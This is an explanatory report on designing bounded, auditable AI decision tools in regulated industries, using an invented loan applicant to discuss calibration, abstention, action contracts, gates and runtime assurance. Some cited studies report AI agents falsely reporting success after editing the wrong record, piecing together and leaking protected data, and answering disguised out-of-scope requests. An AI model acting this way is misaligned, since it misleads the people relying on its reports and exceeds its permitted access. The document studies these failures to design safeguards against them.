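# Bounded and auditable reasoning in deployed AI: from research designs to decision tools in regulated industries

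## What bounded and auditable reasoning means in a decision tool

A decision tool is software whose output a person or organisation uses to decide a real case, such as whether to grant a loan, what a scan shows, or whether a batch of medicine may leave the factory. Some tools act alone and others advise a person who makes the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers both kinds in its guidance *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022). It says the people affected should be able to hold someone accountable in either case.

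Many of these tools now contain components that learned their behaviour from data, so their makers cannot specify in advance how the tool will treat each case. Researchers have responded with designs that confine a system to declared tasks, attach a measure of uncertainty to its answers, withhold doubtful answers and leave a record for others to check. Two questions remain. What makes it hard to turn such a design into a tool used to decide real cases? And where developers have finished a set of checks around an AI system, how have they and their regulators judged it?

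In an invented example, Maria runs a small catering business and asks a bank for an $18,000 loan over four years. Repayments would be about $440 a month, on top of the $1,150 she already pays on other debts. The bank's policy allows total debt payments of up to 40% of monthly income. Her statements show $4,200 coming in each month, so her debt payments would be 38% of her income, within the limit. But $600 of that is a regular transfer from her sister, and the policy does not count family help as income. Without it, her income is $3,600 and the payments would be 44%, so the bank should reject the application. The bank's tool reads the statements and recommends approval or rejection, or abstains.

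### Bounds, audits and assurance

Bounded reasoning is confined to declared inputs, tasks, rules and actions, with a defined response when a case falls outside them. Maria's tool may read three months of statements and a credit file, apply the written lending policy and return one of its three outcomes. It may not search the web for her name. If the statements are illegible, it passes the file to an underwriter, the bank employee who decides on loans. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) uses "bounded" in much this way for a company's model that can answer only yes, no or "to be decided". The model learns to give that last answer during training, whereas other designs add a confidence threshold afterwards.

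In bounded reasoning, designers restrict a system's reasoning on purpose, and they could do so even if the system had unlimited computing power. This differs from the similar-sounding "bounded rationality", which Herbert Simon introduced into economics to describe limits that decision makers cannot escape. People lack the time, information and mental capacity to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough.

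Auditable reasoning leaves a record that lets an outsider establish what the system used, which checks it passed and what permitted it to proceed. For Maria, the record would have to show which deposits the tool counted as income, which version of the policy it applied, and who or what released the recommendation. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that institutions need a record that the system produces as it works, because logs assembled afterwards are evidence of its behaviour but don't contain its reasoning. Seck also separates systems whose outputs people can override from systems that cannot take certain actions until a person approves. The difference matters to an auditor because, where staff can only override, a file with no override may mean that an employee agreed or that nobody looked.

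Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will not fail in specified ways more often than a stated rate. This definition follows *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), in which Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI more reliable but deny that greater reliability amounts to assurance. Testing alone often cannot justify such confidence in a failure rate. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the best prediction is an even chance that it will survive as many again. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours, the level for catastrophic failures in airliners, would take around 115,000 years of testing. Testing starts to look feasible at a rate of one in a thousand, provided that testers run enough cases, draw them at random from those the system will meet in use, and judge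 every result correctly.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler parts, some of which engineers can check by conventional means. The checks, monitors, fallbacks and records around a model make up its assurance layer. The layer around Maria's tool might include ordinary code that recomputes the debt ratio, a check that every income figure matches a line in the statements, a rule that sends low-confidence files to an underwriter, and a log. The first two would miss the sister's transfer, because the ratio is correct for the income supplied and the $600 does match a line. Recognising the transfer as family help takes the same kind of reading that the model does. Bloomfield and Rushby encounter this difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard that has to perceive other vehicles will usually need its own AI.

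### Language models and calibrated confidence

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each fragment that could come next. Developers set its internal numbers, often many billions of them, by training it on very large amounts of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. To answer a question, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. A wrong answer can read as fluently as a correct one. This choice of fragments usually involves some chance, so the same loan file can produce different answers on different runs. The model generates any explanation of its answer by the same process, so the explanation is not necessarily a record of what determined the answer. An "agent" is a language model connected to tools, such as a database search, that can work through several steps before it finishes.

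Confidence here means the stated probability that an answer is right. It is calibrated when it matches observed frequency, so that 90% of the answers a system gives at 90% confidence are right. Checking calibration takes many answers, so Maria's file alone could not show whether "90%" was the correct figure for it. Developers can sometimes derive the figure from a model's internal probabilities, but vendors often don't release those, so many researchers ask the model to state a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one; lower is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and says 25% each time scores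 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A tool that looks calibrated across all applications could therefore still be overconfident on the difficult files.

### The application in a research prototype

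A research team builds the first version. The team has 1,000 old applications, including Maria's, and a panel of underwriters has agreed on the right answer to each. The system answers 800, gets 760 of those right, and abstains on 200. The team can report that its system answers 80% of cases (the coverage) with an error rate of 5% among the cases it answers (the selective risk). On Maria's file the model's confidence is low, so the system abstains. This helps the reported error rate, which a wrong approval would have raised, and nobody has to review the file afterwards.

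Some public tests share this feature. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores answers to factual questions on an index that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. This discourages guessing and produces a different ranking from accuracy alone. In its autumn 2026 standings, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon led the index. For a loan department, though, such an index omits the cost of the staff who would handle the refusals.

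### The same application in production

The bank now runs the tool on 1,000 applications a week. If the abstention rate holds, 200 of them need human review. At 20 minutes each, that is about 67 hours of work a week, or nearly two full-time jobs. The bank can pay for the staff, let applicants wait, or lower the confidence threshold and accept more errors.

The 5% error rate may well not hold. The team's test files were clean scans from the bank's archive. Maria photographs her statement with a phone, and the picture cuts off the column that names the sender of each deposit. Another applicant earns her income through an app that did not exist when the archive files came in. The archive was not a random sample of the files that arrive now, so Bloomfield and Rushby's condition for statistical testing fails. TechTarget's *How CIOs should architect trust in AI*, a practitioner's guest post, gives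 a similar explanation for pilots that succeed and then disappoint. It says a narrow scope had been managing the risk without anyone saying so. The post offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible.

It can also be hard to find out whether the tool was right. The bank may need four years to learn whether Maria repays a loan, and if it rejects her, it never learns whether she would have. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, account for this in their method for qualifying agents. They can score saved test runs against known answers, but the correctness of an answer is generally unknown at the moment of use. Developers report the same problem in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey responses about 86 deployed or pilot systems. One team's tool helped clinicians obtain insurance approvals,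 and the team got feedback only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. Three-quarters of the 20 teams worked without a formal benchmark.

The model itself may also change. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models from outside vendors. A team's prompts and tests come to depend on how one version behaves, and Pan and colleagues found that a newer version can break the workflow. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason. Maria's bank would face the same problem whenever its vendor withdrew the version behind the 5% figure, and it would need new applications with agreed answers to produce a new figure. The interviewed teams mostly coped by restricting their tools, with 16 of the 20 using structured workflows laid out in advance. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.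 These figures date from 2025 and over-represent the researchers' professional networks, so they are better evidence of why teams impose bounds than of how many teams do.

Suppose, finally, that a regulator asks four years later why the bank rejected Maria. In consumer credit, according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), the record behind a decision must allow someone to reconstruct the principal reasons in a form fit to disclose to the consumer. Most agent frameworks produced logs good enough for debugging, but in the production deployment the paper describes, none produced a record of each decision that met this duty without extra machinery. This was partly because one agent fetched documents, another reasoned over them and a third combined the results, so the developers had to record the messages between agents. Rerunning Maria's case may not help either if the vendor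 has retired the model.

### Accuracy, warning and proof

A decision tool may be accurate, it may signal which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and its operator may be able to prove either of these to an outsider. These three properties are easy to confuse, but a tool can have any one of them without the other two.

A familiar problem is a tool that is usually right but gives no warning when it may be wrong. In the tests reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an OpenAI model was right about 82% of the time while stating a confidence of about 98%. A bank that sent only answers with a stated confidence below 90% to an underwriter would probably catch few of the errors. It is harder to notice when a tool reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for an auditing system, gives a constructed example in which two chains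 of clinical reasoning reach the same correct score and recommend the same drug treatment, but only one is sound. The other confuses the patient's age with other values, skips a rule about age, infers high blood pressure from a blood test when the clinical note states it outright, and merges two rules that should be applied separately. An audit that checked only final answers would pass both. Because the example is constructed, it shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

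A system can also be relatively inaccurate but good at signalling which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Qwen-3.7-Plus was among the least accurate, yet its stated confidence was the best of the 16 at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Across all the systems, accuracy and this ranking ability were essentially uncorrelated (−0.12). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet a 76% reliability threshold, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. Both review rates assume that reviewers succeed 90% of the time, which the study did not measure. A reliability of 76% is also low. Bloomfield and Rushby's tentative scale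 puts even "weak" assurance at around one failure in a thousand, though they mean harmful failures, not every wrong answer.

Seck calls a system's ability to warn "governability" and argues that it may matter more to institutions than accuracy. In Seck's own test on insurance appeals, the proposed system sent its wrong answers to human review, while two simpler agents each let five or six errors through unflagged. The result is encouraging, but the test had only 11 cases, and the abstract reports 10 correct answers while describing two wrong ones.

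A system can offer proof without the other two, as an example from mathematics shows. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled only 9, or 10.3%. Saying "50%" every time would have earned a better Brier score. The confidence figures were badly wrong as probabilities, though they carried some information, since the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Yet each of the nine results comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a stranger can verify the argument without trusting the model. A few of the proofs take geometric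 facts as given. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind, so Khaitan and colleagues had to check that separately.

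## Explicit limits and how software enforces them

Restrictions like those that Pan and colleagues' teams relied on take three forms, which offer very different protection. A developer can state a limit in a document, such as the instructions a model receives with every request. A separate program can try to detect whether each incoming request falls within the limit. Or the developer can enforce the limit in code, so that the tool cannot issue the forbidden action.

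Suppose Maria's bank adds a chat box where applicants can ask about their files. The tool is allowed to look up which documents have arrived, but not to change the terms of an application, which is an underwriter's job. Maria types, "Did my March statement arrive, and can you lower the loan to $12,000?" A good response would answer the question about the statement and pass the requested change to an underwriter.

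### One request under three kinds of limit

With a declared limit, the bank tells the model to answer questions about documents and never to change an application. The model processes this text together with Maria's message, so its compliance depends on the same fallible process as its other answers. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow such instructions. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, instructions for 21 single-purpose roles, including what to handle and what to refuse. They then asked general-knowledge questions outside all of the roles, both plainly and reworded to resemble questions that the role allowed.

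In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the reworded ones. Llama-3.3 fell from 70% to 4%. A Mistral model did best on the reworded questions, refusing 76%, but it also refused 27% of the questions it should have answered. The paper's introduction gives an average failure rate of 71% on reworded questions, but its results table suggests that 71 percentage points is the drop in refusals for three of the larger models, which failed on 83% of the reworded questions. Reminding the models of their role in the prompt helped considerably, and newer models may do better. Maria isn't disguising anything, but her message also looks like an ordinary question about documents. If the model can call a function that edits applications, a mistake here changes her loan.

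The bank could instead use a scope detector that labels each message as inside or outside the scope before it reaches the model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes such a detector, warns that it may reject legitimate requests, perhaps more often for some groups of users than for others, or accept requests that it should stop. A further problem is that neither label is right for Maria's message, since labeling it "inside" would let the change request through and labeling it "outside" would deny her an answer about her statement.

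Some detectors have this problem by design. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) assumes that every utterance has exactly one intent, either in scope or out of it. The labels in its source data allowed an utterance to have no intent, one or several, so the researchers had to merge intents that occurred together. A developer could split Maria's message in two before labelling it, but a program would already have to interpret the message to split it correctly.

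*ReIn* (2026), a study of how conversational systems recover from errors, separates two kinds of partly supported request. In the first, the user asks for an unsupported action in a supported domain, as Maria does when she asks the document service to change her loan. In the second, the user asks for a supported action with an unsupported detail. Maria's request for $12,000 would be of this second kind if the tool could lower loans, but only in steps of $5,000. It would probably be harder to detect, because "lower the loan to $13,000" would be valid and is worded almost the same way. *ReIn*'s recovery plan passes both kinds to a person.

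To enforce the limit, the bank gives the tool a function that lists documents but none that edits applications. The tool can then answer the first half of Maria's message, and nothing the model writes can change her loan. The model might still tell her that it has lowered the loan. It could also give her financial advice without calling a function, for example if she asked whether closing her credit card would help. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats such advice as a risk even when it is technically correct. In its example, a user asks for a diagnosis from an assistant that should only explain how to use a clinical research platform.

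*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) extends enforcement to answers. A language model may help work out what the user is asking and may word the reply, but ordinary code produces the figure. The code compares the request with a list of question types it can answer. The tool then restates the question, and the user confirms it before the code looks anything up. Maria would see "You want to know whether your March statement arrived" and could notice that the second half of her request was missing. If a request fits no listed type, the tool asks for clarification or declines. Wu calls this "structural abstention" because it needs no estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong. The tool therefore declines many reasonable questions. Wu describes a system built on this pattern at Apple between 2021 and 2024 but gives no figures for its accuracy or use, so the paper supports the logic of the design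 but doesn't show how well it worked.

### Why free text has no clear edge

On a web form, the designer chooses the fields and can list what each one accepts. A chat box accepts any sentence, so the designer has to describe the boundary by meaning, and some questions fit more than one category. "Did my March statement arrive?" is about documents and "Will you approve me?" is about the decision, but "Does my March statement show enough income?" is about both. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training small models on a single narrow subject, raises this problem even in engineering, where the analysis of one type of beam has to be separated from general structural mechanics. It leaves open how to handle partly overlapping questions.

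Free text also makes it hard to say how reliable a tool is inside its boundary. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) explains that such a claim depends on how often each combination of intent, language, expertise, conversation history and document type occurs. It cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The model would be right about 87% of the time if nine in ten requests resembled the first set, but only about 59% of the time if nine in ten resembled the second. A bank doesn't know which mix it will get before it opens its chat box to users.

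People can type far more things than a tool can do, so many designers let users type anything and put strict limits on the tool's actions.

### Moving a rule from the instructions into code

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested how much this helps at a simulated airline service desk. The booking software carries out any well-formed command, even one that the airline's policy forbids. The agent's instructions included the policy. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, 78% of the failures left a wrong record in the database without producing an error message.

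The researchers then added four short programs that read the booking and could reject a change before it took effect. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the program that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which blocked 161 commands, all correctly. The program for baggage rules blocked 42 commands, only two of them correctly. Code enforces a rule consistently even if the rule is badly written. The researchers developed and tested the programs on the same 50 tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

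Software can enforce a rule only if code can decide from the stored data whether the rule is met. For example, it can check that total debt payments do not exceed 40% of income. It can enforce the rule "Family help does not count as income" only if somebody has already recorded which deposits are family help.

Enforcement can also make a tool less useful. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a program that sits between an agent and the business systems it uses. The program removes records the agent should not see and blocks changes it should not make. In 3,621 trials with four models, the rate of leaks and forbidden changes fell from 57.6% to 0.2% in the main comparison, while the share of requests that the agent fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. The share of runs that did useful, permitted work without a leak rose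 by about 22 percentage points. In four runs, however, the agent pieced together a protected value it had never received and included it in its final answer. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of this software, and the business systems in the test were simulated.

Where a developer places the check also matters. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the position determines which operations the check can detect and which effects it can block. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), the commercial coding agent Claude Code checks individual actions and adds an isolated environment as a further layer, while OpenAI's Codex starts with the isolated environment and asks for approval when the agent needs to reach beyond it. *Permission Denied* (2026) puts the limits in the operating system, where they also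 bind any other program that the agent starts. But an operating system handles files and network connections and doesn't track debt ratios, so the bank would need to check that rule in its own loan software.

### Typed action contracts

In the design proposed in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, April 2026), the developers of a business application write a "typed action contract" for each action the model may take. The contract names the action, lists the inputs it needs and their required form, states who may use it, and points to the application code that carries it out. The model can propose an action but has no direct access to the database.

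A request then goes through a series of checks:

1. The software works out which actions the current user may perform and shows the model only those. If a permission check crashes, the software leaves that action out.
2. When the model proposes an action, the software checks the permission again and validates the inputs. If a field is missing, it tells the model which one, so the model can ask the user for it. If a name matches several clients, it returns the list of matches and changes nothing.
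3. For sensitive or multi-step work, the software holds the proposed actions until the user confirms them.
4. The application carries out the action through the same code that serves its ordinary screens, with its usual security checks.

Sohail and Haider tested their own system in a customer-management application with six actions, using GPT-4o-mini. They wrote 25 tasks in seven categories, including requests the user had no right to make, requests with missing details, ambiguous names, multi-step jobs and routine work. They ran each task once with the full system and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off. The full system completed 23 tasks and executed nothing unsafe. The stripped version completed 17 and changed the wrong client's records twice. In one task, a user asked to update "John's" phone number when there were three Johns. The full system asked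 which one, while the stripped version picked the wrong John and reported success.

The six-task gap came from three ambiguous requests, two multi-step jobs and one routine task. Unauthorized requests did not affect the totals, because the application's own security rejected them when the new filter was off. That security could not catch the edit to the wrong John, because the user was allowed to edit all three clients and the new number was valid.

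A trial this small supports only modest conclusions about rates. If the 25 tasks were a random sample of real use, zero unsafe executions would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The difference between zero and two unsafe executions could also be luck, since two unsafe executions placed at random among the 50 runs would both land in the stripped version about a quarter of the time. The tasks were also not a random sample, because the researchers wrote most of them to provoke failures. They switched off all three layers together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

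Sohail and Haider reply that some of these checks are code and would give the same result on each of a hundred runs. That is fair for the permission filter, as long as the contract states the right permission and no other route leads to the action. But contracts can contain mistakes. One of theirs lacked default values for some client details and caused five validation failures in a row before they fixed it. The trial does show that the design can run in a working application and that one kind of mistake gets past ordinary security checks. The reported 13.5-fold speed-up over manual work is weaker evidence, because the manual times came from industry benchmarks rather than from timing people on these tasks.

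### The Runtime Assurance Contract

An action contract governs only one action. A longer task can go wrong even when every action is permitted, for instance because the policy changed after an underwriter approved the file. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract" that covers the whole task and determines how an agent's authority changes as evidence comes in. It has six components, shown here with invented entries for Maria's bank.

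| Component | What it settles | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy boundary | Whether the agent may take an action alone, needs a review first, or may not take it | It may request a missing statement alone, but a rejection needs review |
| Component eligibility | Which model or program may do which task | Only the tested version may read statements |
| Transition policy | What happens next, such as retry, switch, escalate, act or stop | An illegible statement leads to a request for a new copy |
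| Human authority and capacity | Who may approve, by when, and whether they have time | An available underwriter, within two days |
| Evidence schema | What record each step must leave | File version, policy version, check results, reviewer |
| Hard gates | Which checks must pass before the agent acts | Statements complete, policy current, no open errors |

A hard gate is a mandatory check whose failure blocks an action whatever the other checks say. In Zabolotnii's scheme each gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, or ⊥ for unknown, which covers a check that did not run or gave no result. The permission rule is:

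Permit = [next step = act] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

Each bracket is true or false, ∧ means "and", and g₁ to gₙ are the gates that apply to the case. The agent may act only if the transition policy has selected "act" and every gate has returned 1. If the credit bureau's server is down when the tool handles Maria's application, the gate for a current credit file returns "unknown" and the application waits. To skip a gate as irrelevant, a designer has to record the reason in the policy.

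Failing closed means blocking an action when a check fails or cannot be evaluated. Reddy and colleagues instead let the command through if one of their checking programs crashed, because they did not want bugs in the checks to block legitimate work. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, but a bank would have the least protection at the riskiest moment, when a check is broken. Zabolotnii lists delayed care and denied service among the harms of failing closed. Maria, for example, might lose a catering contract while the bank waits for a server to respond.

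The contract also ties each approval to the versions of the file and policy that the reviewer saw. If Maria uploads a corrected statement after an underwriter approves her file, the approval lapses. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of events to check behaviour like this. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18, and a simpler version that used only the current gate results did so in 12. Because Zabolotnii also wrote the rules and the expected results, this mainly checks that the contract is consistent with itself.

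### Gates compared with a weighted score

Many systems combine their warning signs into one risk score. The software adds up the weights assigned to the signs that are present and refuses the action if the total reaches a threshold. A low risk on one sign can make up for a high risk on another, which cannot happen with gates.

Suppose the bank uses three signs: a name on the statement that doesn't match the applicant's (weight 0.5), a missing monthly statement (0.3), and an out-of-date credit file (0.2). The threshold is 0.6. The gates check for the same three signs and refuse if any is present.

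| Signs present | Score | Score rule, threshold 0.6 | Score rule, threshold 0.2 | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Old credit file | 0.2 | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Missing statement | 0.3 | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Wrong name | 0.5 | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Missing statement, old credit file | 0.5 | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Wrong name, old credit file | 0.7 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

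At a threshold of 0.6, the bank would process an application supported by someone else's bank statement if nothing else was wrong with it. Zabolotnii found the same weakness in a software vendor's introductory documentation. The vendor's example adds three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message when the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's login details scores 0.38 if nothing else looks suspicious, so the message goes through. Another guide from the same vendor avoids the problem by giving each hazard its own threshold.

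Lowering the bank's threshold to 0.2 makes the score rule agree with the gates in every row. Zabolotnii proves more generally that the two rules agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof assumes that all weights and the threshold are positive, each sign is either present or absent, and both rules read the same detectors. It also assumes that the set of cases includes, for each sign, at least one case where that sign appears alone.

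When no sign is present, the score is zero and both rules admit the case. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any single sign is enough to reach it, so the score rule refuses whenever the gates do. If the threshold is higher than the weight of some sign, the score rule admits a case where only that sign appears, while the gates refuse it.

A score can therefore replace a set of gates, but only if the developer sets it so that no sign can offset another. The proof does not cover signs that come in degrees. Scores are useful there because several mild warnings might together justify a closer look even though none would alone. Zabolotnii's contract allows such scores for deciding where a case goes next, but a low score cannot override a failed gate.

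### Tests on constructed cases

Zabolotnii tested the rules on software changes proposed by a coding agent. All the cases are synthetic. Half of the 174 cases in the main set contain a planted fault, such as a password in the code or a change that disables a test, and the rest are harmless. An earlier version of the paper reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies of each other, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the set.

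Of the 87 faulty changes, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent for human review. With weights and a threshold like those in the vendor's example, the score rule admitted 56 of the 63 and all 24 of the rest. The gates admitted none of the 63 and, at first, seven of the 24. They admitted none of the 24 after Zabolotnii improved the detectors using those same cases. The gates also refused two or three harmless changes. When Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it matched the gates on every case, including the mistaken refusals, so the large gap in the first comparison came from the example's settings.

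In another test, the contract and a separately written program that enforced the same policy both matched the labels that two AI judges had assigned to 72 attempted actions. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer this contract to other careful implementations of the same rules.

A tougher test used 124 cases written by an OpenAI model that had seen the policy and a description of the gates but not the code or the earlier cases. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 cases that contained a fault, and the tuned score admitted the same 35. Zabolotnii attributed 19 of these to flaws in the test set-up or to things the detectors were never meant to catch, such as dummy passwords. That left 16 misses among 62 faults that the detectors should have caught, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). Most were passwords in forms that the scanner did not recognise, or changes that stopped tests from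 running.

Better weights or stricter gates could not have caught these without also refusing harmless changes, because a decision rule uses only the detectors' results. The sister's $600 transfer goes undetected for the same reason. Without a detector for family help, Maria's file produces the same results as a flawless one, so any rule that accepts the flawless file must also accept hers. The "unknown" value does not help either, because it applies to checks that exist but could not run, and the bank never created one for family help.

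The bank would have to discover that it needs such a detector, and a good way to find out is to run tests written by someone who has not seen the existing ones. Each set of tests works only once for this purpose, because after Zabolotnii uses the 124 cases to improve the detectors, a perfect score on them will no longer show how many other faults the detectors miss.

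## Measuring uncertainty and deciding when not to answer

Gates catch only the faults that someone thought to look for. To handle other faults, a tool can give each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and withhold answers that score below a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction.

If the tool receives N cases and answers n of them, k wrongly, then

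coverage = n / N

selective risk = k / n

For the research prototype, these are 800/1,000 and 40/800, or 80% and 5%.

A single figure can mislead when models answer different shares of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks better if wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions (0.05% against 8%), but the second looks better if right answers are counted (72% against 4.95%). Neither count shows which model is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions where its confidence is highest. A fair comparison adjusts the thresholds until both models answer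 the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on what errors and referrals cost. C. K. Chow worked on this problem in the 1950s for machines that recognise written characters. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, an error costs E, and passing the case to a person costs R. A right answer costs nothing. Then

expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × E

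cost of referring = R

Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × E < R. Dividing by E and rearranging gives Chow's rule:

answer only if p > 1 − R/E

If an error costs Maria's bank $1,000 and a referral costs $50, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 50/1,000, or 95%. At 97% confidence, answering has an expected cost of $30, so the tool should answer. At 90%, the expected cost is $100, so the file should go to an underwriter.

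The rule works only if p is the true probability. Suppose the tool is overconfident, and its answers are right only 85% of the time on files it scores just above 95%. The bank expects an answer on such a file to cost about $50, but it actually costs an average of 0.15 × $1,000 = $150. The bank therefore loses an average of $100 on each of these files it doesn't refer. If 300 of the week's 1,000 applications score in this range, the tool makes 45 errors instead of the expected 15, which adds $30,000 in losses. The OpenAI model in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* was right about 82% of the time at a stated confidence of 98%, so its typical answer would pass the threshold with an expected cost of $180.

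At these prices, underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. A file that scores 90% but actually has a 97% chance of being safe goes to an underwriter for $50, when answering would have cost $30 on average.

In practice, some errors cost more than others. If a wrong approval costs the bank $5,000 and a wrong rejection $1,000, approvals need 99% confidence and rejections 95%. A full calculation would also include a dollar value for the harm a wrong rejection does to Maria. A referral costs more than the underwriter's time if underwriters also make mistakes or already have too many files.

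### Where a confidence score comes from

Developers have several ways to obtain a score, and the choice depends partly on what the model's vendor makes available.

| Source of the score | How the software gets it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Averages the probabilities the model computed for each fragment of its answer | An interface that returns the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | Text only |
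| Agreement between samples | Runs the same case several times and compares the answers | Text only, but several runs per case |
| Second model | Asks another model to grade the answer | Text only, plus the other model |
| Probe | Uses a small classifier, trained to predict errors from the numbers inside the model | Access to the model's internal numbers |

If a vendor's interface returns only text, a bank can't use token probabilities or probes to estimate uncertainty. It can still use the model's stated confidence, repeated runs or a second model, but it can't check whether token probabilities or probes would have worked better.

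Methods for deciding which answers to withhold differ greatly in how often the withheld answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. When they used average token probabilities, about 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they used semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, the figure was about 85%. Semantic entropy takes more computing time, since a typical set-up draws ten samples per question.

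Repeated runs can show that a tool's answer varies, but they can't expose a mistake it makes every time. If the tool counts the sister's $600 transfer as income in all ten runs on Maria's file, the runs agree and the answer is still wrong. Systems that translate an answer into formal logic several times and compare the translations have the same limit. A second model may misread the transfer too. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models used as judges made mistakes on the same items as the cheaper decision models they were supposed to back up.

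### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

If the tool is right on 85% of the files it scores at 95%, the bank can relabel 95% as 85%, which developers call recalibration. This is worth doing because Chow's rule will then send those files to an underwriter. But a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can change only how many files the tool refers. For any given number of referrals, the tool picks the same files as before.

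Suppose a tool gives four files confidence scores of 99%, 97%, 95% and 90%, and recalibration lowers these to 93%, 89%, 85% and 70%. An underwriter with time to review only one file would choose the last one under either set of scores. If the tool's only mistake is on the second file, recalibration doesn't get that file reviewed any sooner. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that no order-preserving correction changes which files are selected for review, at any level of coverage.

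A tool that gives every file a score of 80% and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which files to decline. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that badly calibrated scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, as long as every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

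The most widely used correction, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With only two options, this keeps cases in the same order of confidence, but with three or more it can occasionally change the order. Suppose the model gives one file's three options probabilities of 63%, 18.5% and 18.5%, and another's 51%, 49% and almost nothing. It is more confident in its top answer on the first file. A temperature of 2 changes the two leading probabilities to about 48% and 50%, so the second file now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot find that such reordering helps a little at best. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling made confidence more accurate but hardly improved the choice of which cases to decline. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice most, because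 the networks' disagreements add information about individual cases.

### The gap between real and ideal selection

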